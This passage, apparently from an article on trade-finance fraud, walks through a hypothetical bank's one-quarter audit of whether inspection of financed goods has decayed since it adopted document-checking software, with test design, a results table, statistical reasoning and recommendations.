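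None of these series shows that lenders are inspecting financed goods less today. Most measure something else, and the container figures, which come closest to counting inspections of traded goods, have been rising.

### A review that takes one quarter

A bank can better judge whether inspection is decaying by using its own records and a few tests. A hypothetical bank, for example, installed document-checking software three years ago and wants to know whether inspection has decayed since.

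Before anyone looks at the data, the head of risk writes down what would count as decay. At least two indicators must have worsened, they must come from records kept by different organisations, and the innocent explanation for each must have been tested and rejected. The rule is a judgement, but setting it in advance stops managers from choosing a convenient one later.

- **Weeks 1 to 3.** Internal audit collects the loan records, survey invoices, certificates and software log.
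- **Weeks 4 to 10.** Surveyors make 30 random visits and a second team recounts the goods at 12 recently inspected sites. Internal audit plants 40 false applications, and experienced examiners reread 100 presentations that the software passed.
- **Weeks 11 to 13.** The head of risk compares the results with the rule.

At $5,000 each, the 42 visits and recounts cost $210,000, or about 0.02% of what the bank has lent on stored goods.

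| | Year before the software | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Lent on stored goods | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Lent on invoices | $500 million | $1,500 million |
| Goods physically inspected | $600 million | $400 million |
| Inspection coverage | 40% | 16% |
| Median age of the last visit | 5 months | 11 months |
| Unannounced visits | 30 of 120 | 6 of 80 |
| Average hours per visit | 6 | 3.5 |
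| Sampled certificates with no evidence of a visit | 2 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Software passes that staff overruled | 6% (first year of use) | 1.5% |
| Frauds found | 3 | 1 |

Inspection coverage fell from 40% to 16%, partly because the bank now finances more invoices and all the inspected goods were in storage. With the earlier mix of loans, coverage would still have fallen to about 27%, so 13 of the 24 percentage points come from inspecting less of the same kind of business. The last visits are also older at sites without sensors, and unannounced visits have become rarer even at warehouses whose rules have not changed, so sensors and rule changes do not fully explain these two trends.

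The shorter visits are less worrying. Surveyors now use handheld scanners, and the second team's recount matched their counts at all 12 sites. Twelve sites are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 22%, but the bank has no good reason to treat shorter visits as a sign of decay.

The nine certificates without evidence of a visit are a bigger problem. Extra record checks cannot explain them, because the bank had ordered a visit for every certificate in the sample. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between the two samples about one time in 20.

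Staff are probably missing most of the software's mistakes, though they say they overrule it less often because it has improved. Experienced examiners, who could not see the earlier decisions, find that the software wrongly passed 8 of the 100 presentations they checked. The 95% confidence interval for that error rate is about 4% to 15%, well above the 1.5% that staff overrule.

The planted applications test whether a pass from the software changes what staff do. All 40 have an invented invoice and documents that agree. Internal audit randomly chooses 20 to show the software's pass, and the other 20 show the result as "not yet available". Staff contact the buyer in 7 of the first group and 15 of the second. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40. Some of the difference may arise because the missing result makes staff more careful than usual.

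The random visits find that two of 30 lots contradict their documents. One is missing metal, and another lender also claims the other. The confidence interval for the share of lots that contradict their documents is about 1% to 22%. The bank made no random visits before, so this result is a baseline for next year. The fall from three detected frauds to one is too small to support a conclusion, and the bank would see the same fall if fraud had continued but it had found less of it.

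Inspection has decayed under the rule, because the bank's loan records show that it inspects less often and the inspection company's files show that some certificates were issued without a visit. The planted test also suggests that a pass makes staff less likely to contact buyers, but it cannot show why warehouse visits fell. The bank cut its survey budget in the same year it installed the software, and either change could be the cause.

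The bank should start with the $600 million of stored goods that nobody inspected in the latest year, visiting the largest borrowers first and without notice. It should also refuse certificates that arrive without weighing tickets, and show staff the software's result only after they have decided whether to contact the buyer.
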